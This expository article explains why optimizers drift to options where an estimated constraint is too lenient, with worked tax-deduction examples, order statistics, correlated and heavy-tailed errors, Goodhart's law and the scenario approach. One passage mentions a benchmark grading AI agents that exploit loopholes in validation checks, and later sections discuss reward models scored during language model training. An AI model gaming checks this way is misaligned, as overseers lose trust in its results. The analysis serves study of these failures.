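# How optimizers exploit errors in estimated constraints

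## What is an estimated constraint, and what is the optimizer's curse?

An optimizer is a procedure that searches a set of options for the one with the best score. Examples include route planners, trading algorithms and the training procedures of machine learning. Most optimizers work under constraints, which are limits that an option has to respect however well it scores. Often nobody can write the limit down as a formula, or checking it for every option would be impractical, so the optimizer relies on an estimate, such as a statistical model of past cases. The estimate will be too strict for some options and too lenient for others. A search for the best score tends to end at an option for which the estimate is too lenient, because lenient errors let through high-scoring options that the real limit forbids. The chosen option therefore breaks the real limit more often than the estimate's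 average accuracy suggests. This effect is related to the optimizer's curse, a bias that decision analysts described for estimates of an option's value.

Suppose a company uses software to look for ways to lower its tax bill. The software generates thousands of schemes (arrangements of subsidiaries, loans and licences), computes the profit after tax under each, discards every scheme that a model predicts to be unlawful, and returns the most profitable of the rest. Even if the model is right about 95% of schemes, it doesn't follow that the returned scheme has only a 5% chance of being unlawful. The 95% describes schemes in general, but the software picks the most profitable one, and unlawful schemes that the model fails to catch are likely to be among the most profitable.

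The company is invented, but the parts of its software exist. Alarie (2018), in *Turning Standards into Rules Part 1*, described algorithms that learn from the facts and outcomes of past tax cases to predict the outcome of a new one. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, built a program that searches sequences of corporate steps, such as founding a subsidiary or licensing a patent to it, for structures that leave a high profit after tax. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, asked o1-preview, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, for 36 complete tax strategies. A tax law expert found that 11 of them worked, and one of those appears to be new.

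### The terms

The optimizer chooses an option x to minimize the objective c(x), here the tax bill. (Maximizing a profit is the same as minimizing its negative.) The true constraint, h(x) ≤ 0, is the real limit. An option has room to spare if h(x) is negative, is at the boundary if h(x) is zero, and violates the limit if h(x) is positive. The estimated constraint, ĥ(x) ≤ 0, is the model of that limit that the optimizer has to satisfy. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation.

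Suppose the company pays a sister company to use a patent, and the law lets it deduct only as much as an unrelated company would have paid. A court with all the evidence would set that limit at $40 million, so h(x) = x − 40, where x is the deduction in millions of dollars. The company's model estimates the limit at $46 million, so ĥ(x) = x − 46. Every extra million deducted lowers the tax bill, so the optimizer raises x to 46, where ĥ(x) = 0 and h(x) = 6. The company has claimed $6 million too much, and this excess over the true limit is the overstep.

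In this example the model underestimates the constraint, so ĥ(x) is lower than h(x) and the option looks safer than it is. The term "underestimate" can be confusing, because a model that underestimates the constraint puts the permitted amount too high. Thind and colleagues call the difference h − ĥ the residual, and describe it as optimistic when it is positive. If the model had overestimated the constraint instead, it might have put the permitted amount at only $34 million. The company would then have given up a lawful deduction of $6 million, which would have cost it money but broken no rule.

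Either error matters only when the constraint is active, meaning that the chosen option meets it with nothing to spare and a looser limit would give a better result. If the company had paid only $20 million for the patent, a model that was off by $6 million in either direction would have led to the same tax return. Active constraints are common, because a limit that never worsens the result is seldom worth modelling. In two of the simulated problems that Thind and colleagues studied, the estimated constraint (with a margin they had added) was active at 64% of the options the optimizer returned in one problem and 70% in the other.

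Language models do underestimate the legal flaws in tax schemes. Blair-Stanek and colleagues took 36 known strategies and changed one step in each so that it would no longer work. They then asked four models whether the altered strategies were at least viable, which in American tax practice means that a taxpayer has a reasonable enough basis to hope to escape penalties. An expert would have said no every time. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14, Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20, and Meta's smaller Llama 3.3 accepted 31. When asked the stricter question of whether the strategies were legally correct, the first three models accepted none, but the researchers had reworked the altered steps until those models rejected them all. All four models are now old, and the direction of the error matters more than the counts.

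People estimate constraints because in many fields there is no formula for the true one. *Optimization with Constraint Learning*, a survey of the practice by Fajemisin, Maragno and den Hertog (2021), gives the example of the World Food Programme, which wants the cheapest food basket that meets people's nutritional needs and that they will be willing to eat. Nutrients can simply be added up, but palatability can't, and it differs between populations, so a model has to learn it from the scores of other baskets. The survey's other example is radiotherapy, where doctors want the greatest chance of controlling a tumour while keeping the risk of complications in each nearby organ below a limit. The usual formulas for that risk are based on population averages, but some patients suffer radiation poisoning from a treatment that others tolerate well. In other fields the true constraint can be computed,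 but doing so often takes too much time or computing power. For example, Thind and colleagues design water networks in which every junction must keep a minimum pressure, and a simulator can check a design but is often too slow or demanding to run for each new decision.

### The original result

The optimizer's curse originally concerned the objective, not constraints. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, wrote about decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Their first example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options, each worth exactly zero. The analyst does not know this and has an unbiased estimate for each option, meaning one that is right on average. The errors in the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation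 of one.

The analyst picks the highest of the three estimates. That estimate averages 0.85, but the chosen option is worth zero like the others, so the decision maker should expect a disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest introduces a bias because an option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, though at a diminishing rate, from 0.56 standard deviations with two options to 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

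For costs, where lower is better, the result is a short inequality. Let C₁, …, Cₙ be the true costs of n options and Ĉ₁, …, Ĉₙ unbiased estimates of them. Then, with E for the average over the estimation errors,

E[minᵢ Ĉᵢ] ≤ minᵢ Cᵢ.

The expected minimum of the noisy values is at most the minimum of the true values. For any option j, the lowest estimate is never higher than the estimate for j, whatever the errors. Averaging over the errors gives E[minᵢ Ĉᵢ] ≤ Cⱼ, and this holds in particular for the option with the lowest true value. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the observation to 1999 work by Mak and others. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive the same bias from Jensen's inequality, a general fact about averages of curved functions.

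One more step brings in the option that the optimizer actually chooses. Call it k, the option with the lowest estimate. Its true cost cannot be lower than the lowest true cost, so

E[Ĉₖ] ≤ minᵢ Cᵢ ≤ E[Cₖ].

On average, the chosen option's estimated cost is at or below the best achievable cost, and its true cost is at or above it. Ben-Haim makes the same argument for values, with the inequalities reversed. The proof requires only that the estimates be unbiased, so the errors need not be normally distributed or independent. The average estimate is strictly below the best achievable cost if the errors sometimes make another option look cheaper than the truly cheapest one.

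The gap depends on the options and is largest when all three are equal, because even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but the results in their 2006 article were wrong, and they replaced them in a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007). In the corrected results, the curse fades as the options grow more distinct, but much more slowly than the 2006 article reported. With neighbouring options one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22. At two standard deviations it is 0.21 rather than 0.05, even though the analyst then picks the right option 92% of the time.

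The curse is also weaker when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks an option with a high estimate. If the errors are always the same, the analyst overestimates half the time and underestimates half the time, so there is no bias on average. For example, overestimating the price of oil raises the estimated value of every drilling plan equally, so it doesn't change which plan the analyst picks.

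Estimates are rarely unbiased in practice, so choosing an option with one half of the data and evaluating it with the other half, which would otherwise work, does not generally remove the optimizer's curse. Models tend to be wrong in systematic ways where data are thin, and a model fitted to fresh data can repeat the error that the optimizer exploited. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates the placement of refugees in cities, in a setting where no way of assigning people could beat random assignment at getting them into work. The standard method, which uses a predictive model both to choose the assignments and to evaluate them, still reported gains of around 60%. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported such gains, all but two relied on this method. Gains of the published size can therefore appear when there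 is no real improvement, though the simulation does not show that the published gains arose this way. One of the refugee-matching teams has since established real gains using a method without a predictive model.

Bastani and colleagues call the effect the winner's curse, an older term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

### When the error is in the constraint

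In all of these examples, the decision maker ends up with something worth less than expected, though it may still be the best option available. With three equal options, no other choice would have done better. An error in the constraint can instead lead to a choice that breaks the real limit. The company with the patent can calculate its tax saving exactly. At a tax rate of 25%, a deduction of $46 million saves $11.5 million, while the best lawful claim would have saved $10 million. The objective is correct, and by that measure the software has beaten the best lawful result. But the deduction exceeds the legal limit, and as long as nobody checks this, the breach looks like good performance.

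The two kinds of error therefore need separate measures. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) distinguishes the optimal value error, which is the gap between the objective value the optimizer finds and the true best value, from the feasibility error, which is the amount by which the chosen option violates the true constraint. When a company or an engineer reuses the same estimated constraint with new prices or demands, the frequency of violations matters as well as their size. Thind and colleagues call this frequency the selected risk, defined as the probability, over the objectives that may come up, that the option the optimizer returns violates the true constraint.

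A constraint also works as a threshold, so an error in it may have no effect until it admits an option that should have been excluded, whereas an error in the objective makes the result fall short in proportion to the error's size. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) illustrates this with a limit on the chance of high costs. The experiment adds deliberate errors to the cost estimates used by the selection rule. Unbiased noise of up to 30% caused no violation. Systematically underestimating cost caused none up to 10%, then a violation of 0.70% at an underestimate of 30%, 9.2% at 40% and 33.1% at 50%. Small biases only moved the choice from one permissible strategy to another. However, a bias below 10% is not necessarily safe. Selection with one predictor whose overall bias was within that range still violated the limit,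 because the predictor underestimated the rare, very expensive cases.

The threshold creates a bias even without a search for the best option. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes how people systematically overvalue uncertain prospects that they accept because the estimated value exceeds a positive threshold. An option that passes a safety test may likewise have passed partly because of a lucky error. An optimizer adds to the problem because, among the options that pass, it favors those that benefit most from a lenient boundary.

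### Knowing violations and defective rules

People also break limits on purpose or find lawful ways to do what a rule was meant to prevent. Both can look like the effect described here, but neither is an estimation error.

An optimizer can knowingly violate a constraint even when its estimate ĥ is accurate. Blair-Stanek and colleagues observe that many tax strategies are viable but not correct. These strategies would fail in court, and the taxpayers who use them hope that no auditor will question them. Such a taxpayer may have an excellent estimate of the law and choose not to follow it. More audits might deter this taxpayer, but a more accurate model of the law would not.

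When a rule is defective, an optimizer can estimate it perfectly and comply with it, yet still produce a result that the rule's writers did not want, so the remedy is to improve the rule. Fratrič and colleagues separate the tax that governments lose through flawed laws (the policy gap) from the tax they lose through evasion and avoidance (the compliance gap), and they note that loopholes in flawed laws contribute to avoidance. Their test case is the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a chain of subsidiaries that multinationals used to avoid billions of dollars in tax between roughly 2000 and 2020. In their simulation, corporate structures that did the same business in the same countries ended up with very different after-tax profits, and the most profitable group relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law.

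| | Estimated constraint | True constraint | Intention behind the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | satisfied, ĥ(x) ≤ 0 | violated, h(x) > 0 | violated |
| Knowing violation | violated, ĥ(x) > 0 | violated, h(x) > 0 | violated |
| Defective rule | satisfied, ĥ(x) ≤ 0 | satisfied, h(x) ≤ 0 | violated |

Tests of AI systems have begun to make similar distinctions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives a worse grade to an agent that exploits loopholes in a validation check than to one that makes mistakes through negligence rather than intent. It does not penalize an agent for producing a correct result that happens to pass a flawed check.

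The rows of the table can be hard to tell apart from the outside. The program of Fratrič and colleagues works on a formal version of the tax rules, which people and language models translated from the legal text. If the program finds a surprisingly profitable structure, that structure is a loophole if the translation is faithful, but unlawful if it violates a condition of the statute that the translation left out. In the second case, the program has found an error in its estimate of the law.

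## Why does an optimizer end up where the boundary is most underestimated?

A program that searches for profitable corporate structures will tend to find the errors in its version of the tax rules, although nobody told it to look for them. The same goes for any optimizer with an estimated constraint, provided that four things are true:

- The objective improves towards the limit, so the best permitted option lies right at it.
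- The estimate's errors differ between options.
- The optimizer compares many options.
- Nothing except the estimate holds the optimizer back.

Under these conditions, the optimizer takes each option as far as its estimated limit allows. If the estimate is too lenient, the optimizer can take the option further and get a higher score than the true limit would allow. The options with the largest errors of this kind therefore rise in the ranking, and the optimizer tends to return one of them.

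Software makes it easy to compare many options, and statistical models are rarely wrong by the same amount everywhere. It is less obvious that the best option should lie at the limit. In *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024) studied design problems in which nobody knows beforehand which designs will work. In every real-world benchmark they analysed, the best design lay on the boundary between designs that work and designs that fail. They give the example of an engineer who wants the lightest aircraft wing that can bear the load, and so removes material until the wing is about to break. The benchmarks all involved physical limits, which designers discover by trying to improve performance. Tian and colleagues note that when users impose a limit themselves, the best option may lie well inside it.

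### A worked example

Suppose a company has K schemes for deducting licence fees, and the law allows a deduction of up to 100 under each. The company doesn't know these limits and has only an estimate of each one. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Every extra unit of deduction saves the same amount of tax, so the company's software picks the scheme with the highest estimated limit and deducts exactly that amount.

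The estimated limit of scheme i is 100 + 10Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is a standard normal variable. The company breaks the law if the largest of the K errors is positive. Each error is negative with probability 1/2, so all K of them are negative with probability 2^(−K), and

P(violation) = 1 − 2^(−K).

With two schemes, for example, there are four equally likely combinations of signs. The company stays within the legal limit only when both estimates are too low, so it violates the limit 75% of the time.

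The mean overstep is 10 times the expected value of the largest Z. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general formula for the expected values of ranked normal variables, which for the largest of K reduces to

E[max Z] = K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The integral has to be computed numerically for most K.

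| Number of schemes K | Chance of violation | Mean overstep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 5.6 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 11.6 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 15.4 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 25.1 |

The mean overstep is zero for a single scheme because a claim below 100 counts as a negative overstep. Violation is close to certain after only ten schemes, but the mean overstep keeps growing slowly with K, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of K. It is about 32 for a search through a thousand schemes and about 49 for a search through a million.

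### Going up to a boundary and choosing among boundaries

The table combines two effects. With one scheme, there is nothing to choose from and the estimate is unbiased, yet the company breaks the law half the time, by 8.0 on average when it does. This is the boundary effect, which comes from going right up to an estimated limit that is as likely to be too high as too low. A company that picked one of ten schemes at random would also break the law half the time. Picking the scheme with the highest estimated limit adds the selection effect, which raises the chance of breaking the law by 46.9 percentage points when there are five schemes. The selection effect also accounts for all of the mean overstep, so a safety margin large enough for one scheme is too small for ten.

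A satellite design shows the boundary effect nearly in isolation. In *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026) optimized a pair of telecommunication satellites that share a rocket, to maximize how long one of them could hold its position in orbit. The best design lasted 20.4 years and lay exactly on two limits, the time the satellite takes to climb to its orbit and the amount of electric propellant it can carry. They then ran 10,000 simulations of this design with random errors in quantities such as thruster efficiency. The design exceeded the climbing time limit in 50.45% of the simulations and the propellant limit in 50.30%. It never exceeded the three limits that had room to spare.

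The optimizer had little opportunity here to favor designs with lenient estimates, because an error in thruster efficiency affects every design in much the same way. But the design had two active constraints, which depend on almost entirely different sources of error, according to the researchers' sensitivity analysis. Such a design would meet both limits only about a quarter of the time. Each further active constraint with its own independent error would halve the chance again, even if the optimizer could never choose between lenient and strict estimates.

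Thind and colleagues isolated the selection effect in two simulated chemical plants. They compared the options the optimizer returned with unchosen options equally close to the estimated boundary. For both sets, they measured coverage, the share of cases in which the estimate plus its margin was at least as strict as the true constraint. In almost every run, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points lower at the returned options. Since both sets were equally close to the boundary, the gap shows that the optimizer was moving to the parts of the boundary where the estimate was too lenient.

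Selection matters less when the true limits differ widely, just as the optimizer's curse shrinks when the options' true values are far apart. In Smith and Winkler's corrected results, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 standard deviations when neighbouring options are three standard deviations apart. For three schemes with true limits of 70, 100 and 130, the mean overstep would be only 0.7. The company would still break the limit slightly more than half the time, and moving the limits further apart wouldn't bring that rate below about 50%. This is because the company goes right up to the estimated limit, which is too high as often as it is too low.

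### What happens when a premise fails

If the company needs to deduct only 60, the constraint is inactive and the company stays within the law. Thind and colleagues created a similar situation by adding to the objective a penalty that pulled the optimizer towards a point inside the true limit. As they raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 1,000, coverage at the returned options rose, reaching 100% in 28 of 30 runs. This was a diagnostic test, not a proposed remedy, because such a heavy penalty overrides the original objective.

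Now suppose the errors don't differ between schemes, and the model estimates every limit at 110. Comparing schemes then doesn't change the outcome, but the company exceeds the limit by 10 whichever scheme it picks. If the model estimates every limit at 90, every scheme is lawful, but the company gives up a deduction of 10. A shared error therefore removes the selection effect but not the boundary effect.

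Having few options also weakens selection, though even a single option can involve some, because of the satisficer's curse that Marks described. Suppose the company has one scheme, which is worth setting up only if it allows a deduction of at least 95. The company goes ahead when its estimate is 95 or more, which happens 69% of the time. It breaks the limit in 72% of those cases instead of 50%, because it has abandoned the scheme when the estimate was much too low.

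A ground-truth check is the most direct safeguard. If a competent authority rules on the chosen scheme before the company uses it, an unlawful scheme leads to some delay but no penalty. A second model is a weaker safeguard. If it makes a new estimate of the chosen scheme's limit, with an independent error of the same typical size, it will approve the claim only if its error is larger than the largest of the K errors in the first set of estimates. The probability of that is 1/(K + 1), or 9% with ten schemes, so the second model stops most of the unlawful claims. But nearly all the claims it approves are unlawful too. If the software can keep submitting schemes until one passes, the second model becomes one more estimated constraint, and the search will tend to end at a scheme whose limit both models overestimate.

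### Why the errors do not cancel

Over many schemes the errors in the example average out to zero, but the damage they cause does not. The software is more likely to use a scheme when the model puts its limit too high, and passes over it in favour of another when the model puts the limit too low. With five schemes, the average error is 11.6 for the scheme the software chooses, even though it is zero across all the estimates.

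The same thing happens when the model only classifies schemes as lawful or unlawful. If 20 of 1,000 schemes are unlawful and the model has an independent 95% chance of being right about each one, then on average it rejects 49 of the 980 lawful schemes and accepts one of the 20 unlawful ones. About 932 schemes pass, and roughly 0.1% of those are unlawful, so a company that picked one of them at random would be very unlikely to pick an unlawful one.

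Now suppose that the 20 unlawful schemes are also the 20 most profitable, perhaps because the law forbids them for saving so much tax. The software returns the most profitable scheme that passes, so it returns a lawful one only if the model rejects all 20 unlawful ones. The probability of that is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The returned scheme is therefore unlawful 64% of the time, even though the model still classifies 95% of schemes correctly. The 49 lawful schemes that the model wrongly rejects don't offset this, because removing a lawful scheme doesn't make an unlawful one less profitable. It is an extreme assumption that every unlawful scheme is more profitable than every lawful one, and a weaker link between profit and illegality would give a lower figure. With no link, the figure would fall back to about 0.1%.

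The consequences of overestimates and underestimates also don't offset each other. In an example from *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (2025), overestimating an uncertain demand may make a plan needlessly cautious, while underestimating it may make the plan impossible to carry out.

### Why a threshold tolerates less error than a ranking

An optimizer uses its estimates of the objective to rank options, and many kinds of error do little harm to a ranking. An error shared by all the options leaves their order unchanged, as with the oil price and the drilling plans. Errors that differ between options can change the order, but small ones mix up only options that are close in value, so the wrong choice is still nearly as good as the right one.

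A constraint compares each estimate with a fixed limit. Suppose three designs put loads of 98, 99 and 101 on a part that can bear 100, and the model underestimates each load by 2. The model still ranks the designs correctly by load, but the third now appears safe at 99. If it is also the cheapest, the optimizer will return it, and the part will break.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes this contrast in a method for training software agents to collect as much reward as possible while keeping their total cost under a limit. The method multiplies the estimated cost by an adjustable weight and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises the weight when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it when below. If the true cost and the estimate are close to the limit but on opposite sides of it, the weight moves in the wrong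 direction and misdirects the next round of training. A poor estimate of the reward, however, can still improve the agent if it ranks the available actions correctly.

Thresholds tolerate some errors, such as the small biases in the cost-limit experiment described earlier. How much they tolerate depends on the option's distance from the limit. An optimizer whose objective improves towards the limit reduces that distance to zero.

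### Correlated errors

The formula 1 − 2^(−K) assumes that the schemes' errors are independent. In practice, similar schemes will have similar errors, because the model estimates those schemes from the same past cases. Suppose every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. Each error then consists of a part that all schemes share and a part of its own. Only the individual parts affect which scheme is selected, and their standard deviation is 10√(1 − ρ). The mean overstep is therefore √(1 − ρ) times its value in the independent case.

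The chance of violation also falls, and at a correlation of 1/2 it is K/(K + 1). One can write each error as the scheme's own random term minus a common random term of the same size. All K errors are negative only if the common term is the largest of the K + 1 terms. Each term is equally likely to be the largest, so the company stays within the law with probability 1/(K + 1) and otherwise breaks it. For other correlations, *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) gives an integral to evaluate numerically. Each cell of the table shows the chance of violation and then the mean overstep.

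| Correlation | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75%, 5.6 | 99.9%, 15.4 | almost 100%, 25.1 |
| 0.5 | 67%, 4.0 | 91%, 10.9 | 99%, 17.7 |
| 0.9 | 57%, 1.8 | 69%, 4.9 | 80%, 7.9 |
| 1 | 50%, 0 | 50%, 0 | 50%, 0 |

More search still makes violation more likely at any correlation between 0 and 1, but it takes far more search to have the same effect as with independent errors. With independent errors, each additional scheme halves the chance of staying within the law. With correlated errors, Pinasco and colleagues prove that for large K this chance falls roughly as K^(1−1/ρ), apart from logarithmic factors. At a correlation of 0.9 the exponent is −1/9, so multiplying the number of schemes by a thousand would cut the chance only to somewhat less than half its previous value.

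Correlation also makes the result less predictable. With 100 schemes and a correlation of 0.9, the mean overstep is 7.9, but the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 9.5. If the shared part is one standard deviation too high, the company can expect to overstep by about 17, and it can't avoid this by switching to another scheme.

Negatively correlated errors are worse than independent ones. If there are two schemes and one estimate is always too high by as much as the other is too low, the software always has a lenient estimate to pick, so it always breaks the limit. The mean overstep rises from 5.6 to 8.0. For normal errors, *Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (2025) proves that correlation can raise the expected maximum to at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times its value under independence, if negative maxima count as zero. Independence is therefore a fairly pessimistic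 assumption for normal errors, though not quite the worst case.

In a continuous search, the selection effect depends on how many substantially different errors the optimizer can reach. An optimizer that can vary a deduction scheme in steps of one dollar has millions of options, but neighbouring options have almost identical errors and add little to the effect. Liu and colleagues make a related distinction between pointwise and uniform guarantees for estimates of an objective. A pointwise guarantee limits the chance of a serious underestimate only for an option fixed in advance, so it does not cover the option that an optimizer picks. A uniform guarantee does, because it limits the chance of a serious underestimate anywhere in the set.

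The gap between the two guarantees can be large. In the tax example, the estimate for any particular scheme is too high by more than 20 only 2.3% of the time, but among 100 schemes with independent errors, at least one estimate is that much too high 90% of the time. The options in a continuous set can't be counted this way, so the standard bounds use a measure of the set's complexity instead. These bounds also shrink exponentially as the sample behind the estimates grows, so enough data can compensate for a richer set of options.

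### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Heavy tails don't change how often the company in the example breaks the law, because the formula 1 − 2^(−K) requires only that the errors be independent and as likely to be positive as negative. But they greatly affect the size of the overstep. If the probability of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x², the largest of K errors grows roughly as the square root of K, so ten times as much search makes the overstep about 3.2 times as large. With normal errors, going from 10 schemes to 100 multiplies the mean overstep by 1.6, and going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by 1.3.

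Heavy tails also affect whether the search finds anything of real value. So far every scheme has had the same true limit, so a high estimate could only be an error. Suppose instead that the true limits vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, while the errors keep their standard deviation of 10. A high estimate may then reflect a high true limit, a lenient error or both. Research on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it, studies this question for objectives.

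If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, they contribute to a very high estimate in fixed proportions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that the true value's share is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the true values, b is the variance of the errors and c is their covariance. Here a is 400, b is 100 and c is zero, so 80% of the excess over 100 is real. With 100 schemes, the software picks one with an estimated limit of about 156 and a true limit of about 145. If schemes with higher true limits also tended to have more lenient errors, with a covariance of 50, the real share would drop to 75%.

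Majka and El-Mhamdi call the normal case benign because the true value keeps rising as the search continues. That is a fair description for an objective but not for a constraint, where the remaining 20% is an overstep that also grows. The company in this example finds schemes that do permit larger deductions, but it claims more than they permit. It would break the law about 77% of the time with 10 schemes and 89% of the time with 100.

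With heavy-tailed errors, even the real gain can disappear. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the search as a random pick among the options whose estimate exceeds a high bar, with errors that are independent of the true values. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the expected true value of the chosen option falls back to the ordinary average as the bar rises. If the errors have a very light tail and the true values have no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, and when that sum is extremely large, the heavier-tailed part is almost always responsible. In the tax example with heavy-tailed errors, a very high estimated limit would belong to a scheme with an ordinary true limit of about 100, and almost all of the excess would be unlawful.

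There is little evidence on which case is typical of estimated constraints. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. The scores looked consistent with light tails, although one sample was ambiguous. However, these models score the quality of answers rather than compliance with a limit. The researchers also had to infer the tail of the errors from the tail of the scores, and they think the errors in such models are unlikely to be independent of the true values.

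Heavy-tailed errors can do more damage when they depend on the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form, in which the errors are heavy-tailed and the largest ones tend to occur where the true value is lowest. As the bar rises, the expected true value of the chosen option falls towards its minimum, zero. It falls faster when the tail of the errors is somewhat lighter, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine the damage. A model of tax law could show a similar pattern if courts are strictest about unusual schemes, where the model has the fewest past cases to learn from. More search would then lead the company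 to schemes with higher estimated limits on deductions but lower actual limits than the schemes it started with.

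## Does a constraint model that is accurate on average protect the option that is chosen?

A company could guard against errors in its estimated limits by testing its plans against many sample cases, or by adding a safety margin large enough to cover most of its model's errors. Testing against sample cases comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds for the option the optimizer chooses, but the guarantee gets weaker when the optimizer has more freedom in what it can choose. A safety margin also comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it normally holds only for an option drawn at random.

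### Limits sampled at random

In the scenario approach, the limit varies with circumstances, and the optimizer looks for the best option that satisfies N randomly sampled limits. Suppose a company claims several tax deductions, and the amount allowed for each depends on which auditor reviews the return. The company asks 999 randomly chosen auditors how much they would allow, and for each deduction it claims the largest amount that all 999 would accept. The violation probability is the chance that another randomly chosen auditor would object.

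With a single deduction, the next auditor objects only if he or she is stricter than all 999 previous auditors. Each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the strictest, so the chance of an objection is 0.1%. With 100 deductions, the chance is 0.1% for each deduction. If the limits are independent, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%.

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved a general result for convex problems, in which any blend of two permitted options is also permitted. Let d be the number of decision variables and V the violation probability of the chosen option. V depends on which samples happened to come up, and for any level ε,

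P(V > ε) ≤ Σᵢ₌₀^(d−1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i samples out of N. The bound holds whatever distribution the samples come from, and the only feature of the problem that enters it is d. It is exact for fully supported problems, in which there are always d samples whose removal, one at a time, would change the solution. For these problems the average violation probability is

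E[V] = d/(N + 1).

With N = 999, that is 0.1% for one variable and 10% for 100 variables. The auditor example gives a slightly lower figure because one auditor is sometimes the strictest on two deductions. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) derives the average from the full distribution and traces it to *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005).

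The formula follows from adding the new sample to the N old ones and solving the problem again. The solution changes if the old one violates the new sample, and stays the same otherwise. The old solution therefore violates the new sample exactly when that sample is one of those that determine the solution of the larger problem. At most d of the N + 1 samples determine that solution, and each is equally likely to be the new one, so the average chance of a violation is at most d/(N + 1).

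Each free variable reduces protection because it gives the optimizer another direction in which to move until it reaches a sampled limit. In two dimensions, the best option typically sits in a corner where two limits cross, and in d dimensions up to d limits can determine its position. Each of these is only the strictest limit in the sample, and the next case may be stricter.

The size of this effect is clearer by comparison with a return that was not optimized. Suppose the company had fixed its tax return before hearing from any auditor, and 10% of all auditors would object to it. The chance that all 999 sampled auditors accept this return is 0.9⁹⁹⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. A return with 100 optimized deductions passes all 999 because the company designed it to, yet about 10% of other auditors would object. This rate is typical rather than the result of an unlucky sample, since the standard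 deviation of V in the fully supported case is only about one percentage point.

More samples lower the average violation probability, but with 100 variables it would take 99,999 to bring it back to 0.1%. Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, shows that (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d − 1) samples are enough to keep V at or below ε with probability 1 − β. This number also grows linearly with d. When there are few variables, the guarantee can be strong. Campi and Garatti draw the narrowest possible strip around 1,650 random points, a problem with three variables. With a probability of about 99.999%, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution the points came from.

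An extra variable adds no risk if it adds no new limit that could constrain the solution. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (Picallo and Dörfler, 2019) gives the example of an option that has to stay inside a ball of random radius. The smallest sampled ball alone determines the solution, whether there are 30 variables or 100. Similarly, if each auditor had limited only the total of the 100 deductions, the strictest auditor's limit alone would have determined the solution, and the average risk would have been 0.1%.

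The scenario approach thus protects the chosen option, but it requires the problem to be convex, which a search through corporate structures is not. Each sample must also be a complete rule that the optimizer can apply to any option, like an auditor who can judge any possible return. Usually the data are past cases, each of which reveals the true constraint for only one option, so someone has to fit a model to estimate it for the others.

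### A margin for a learned limit

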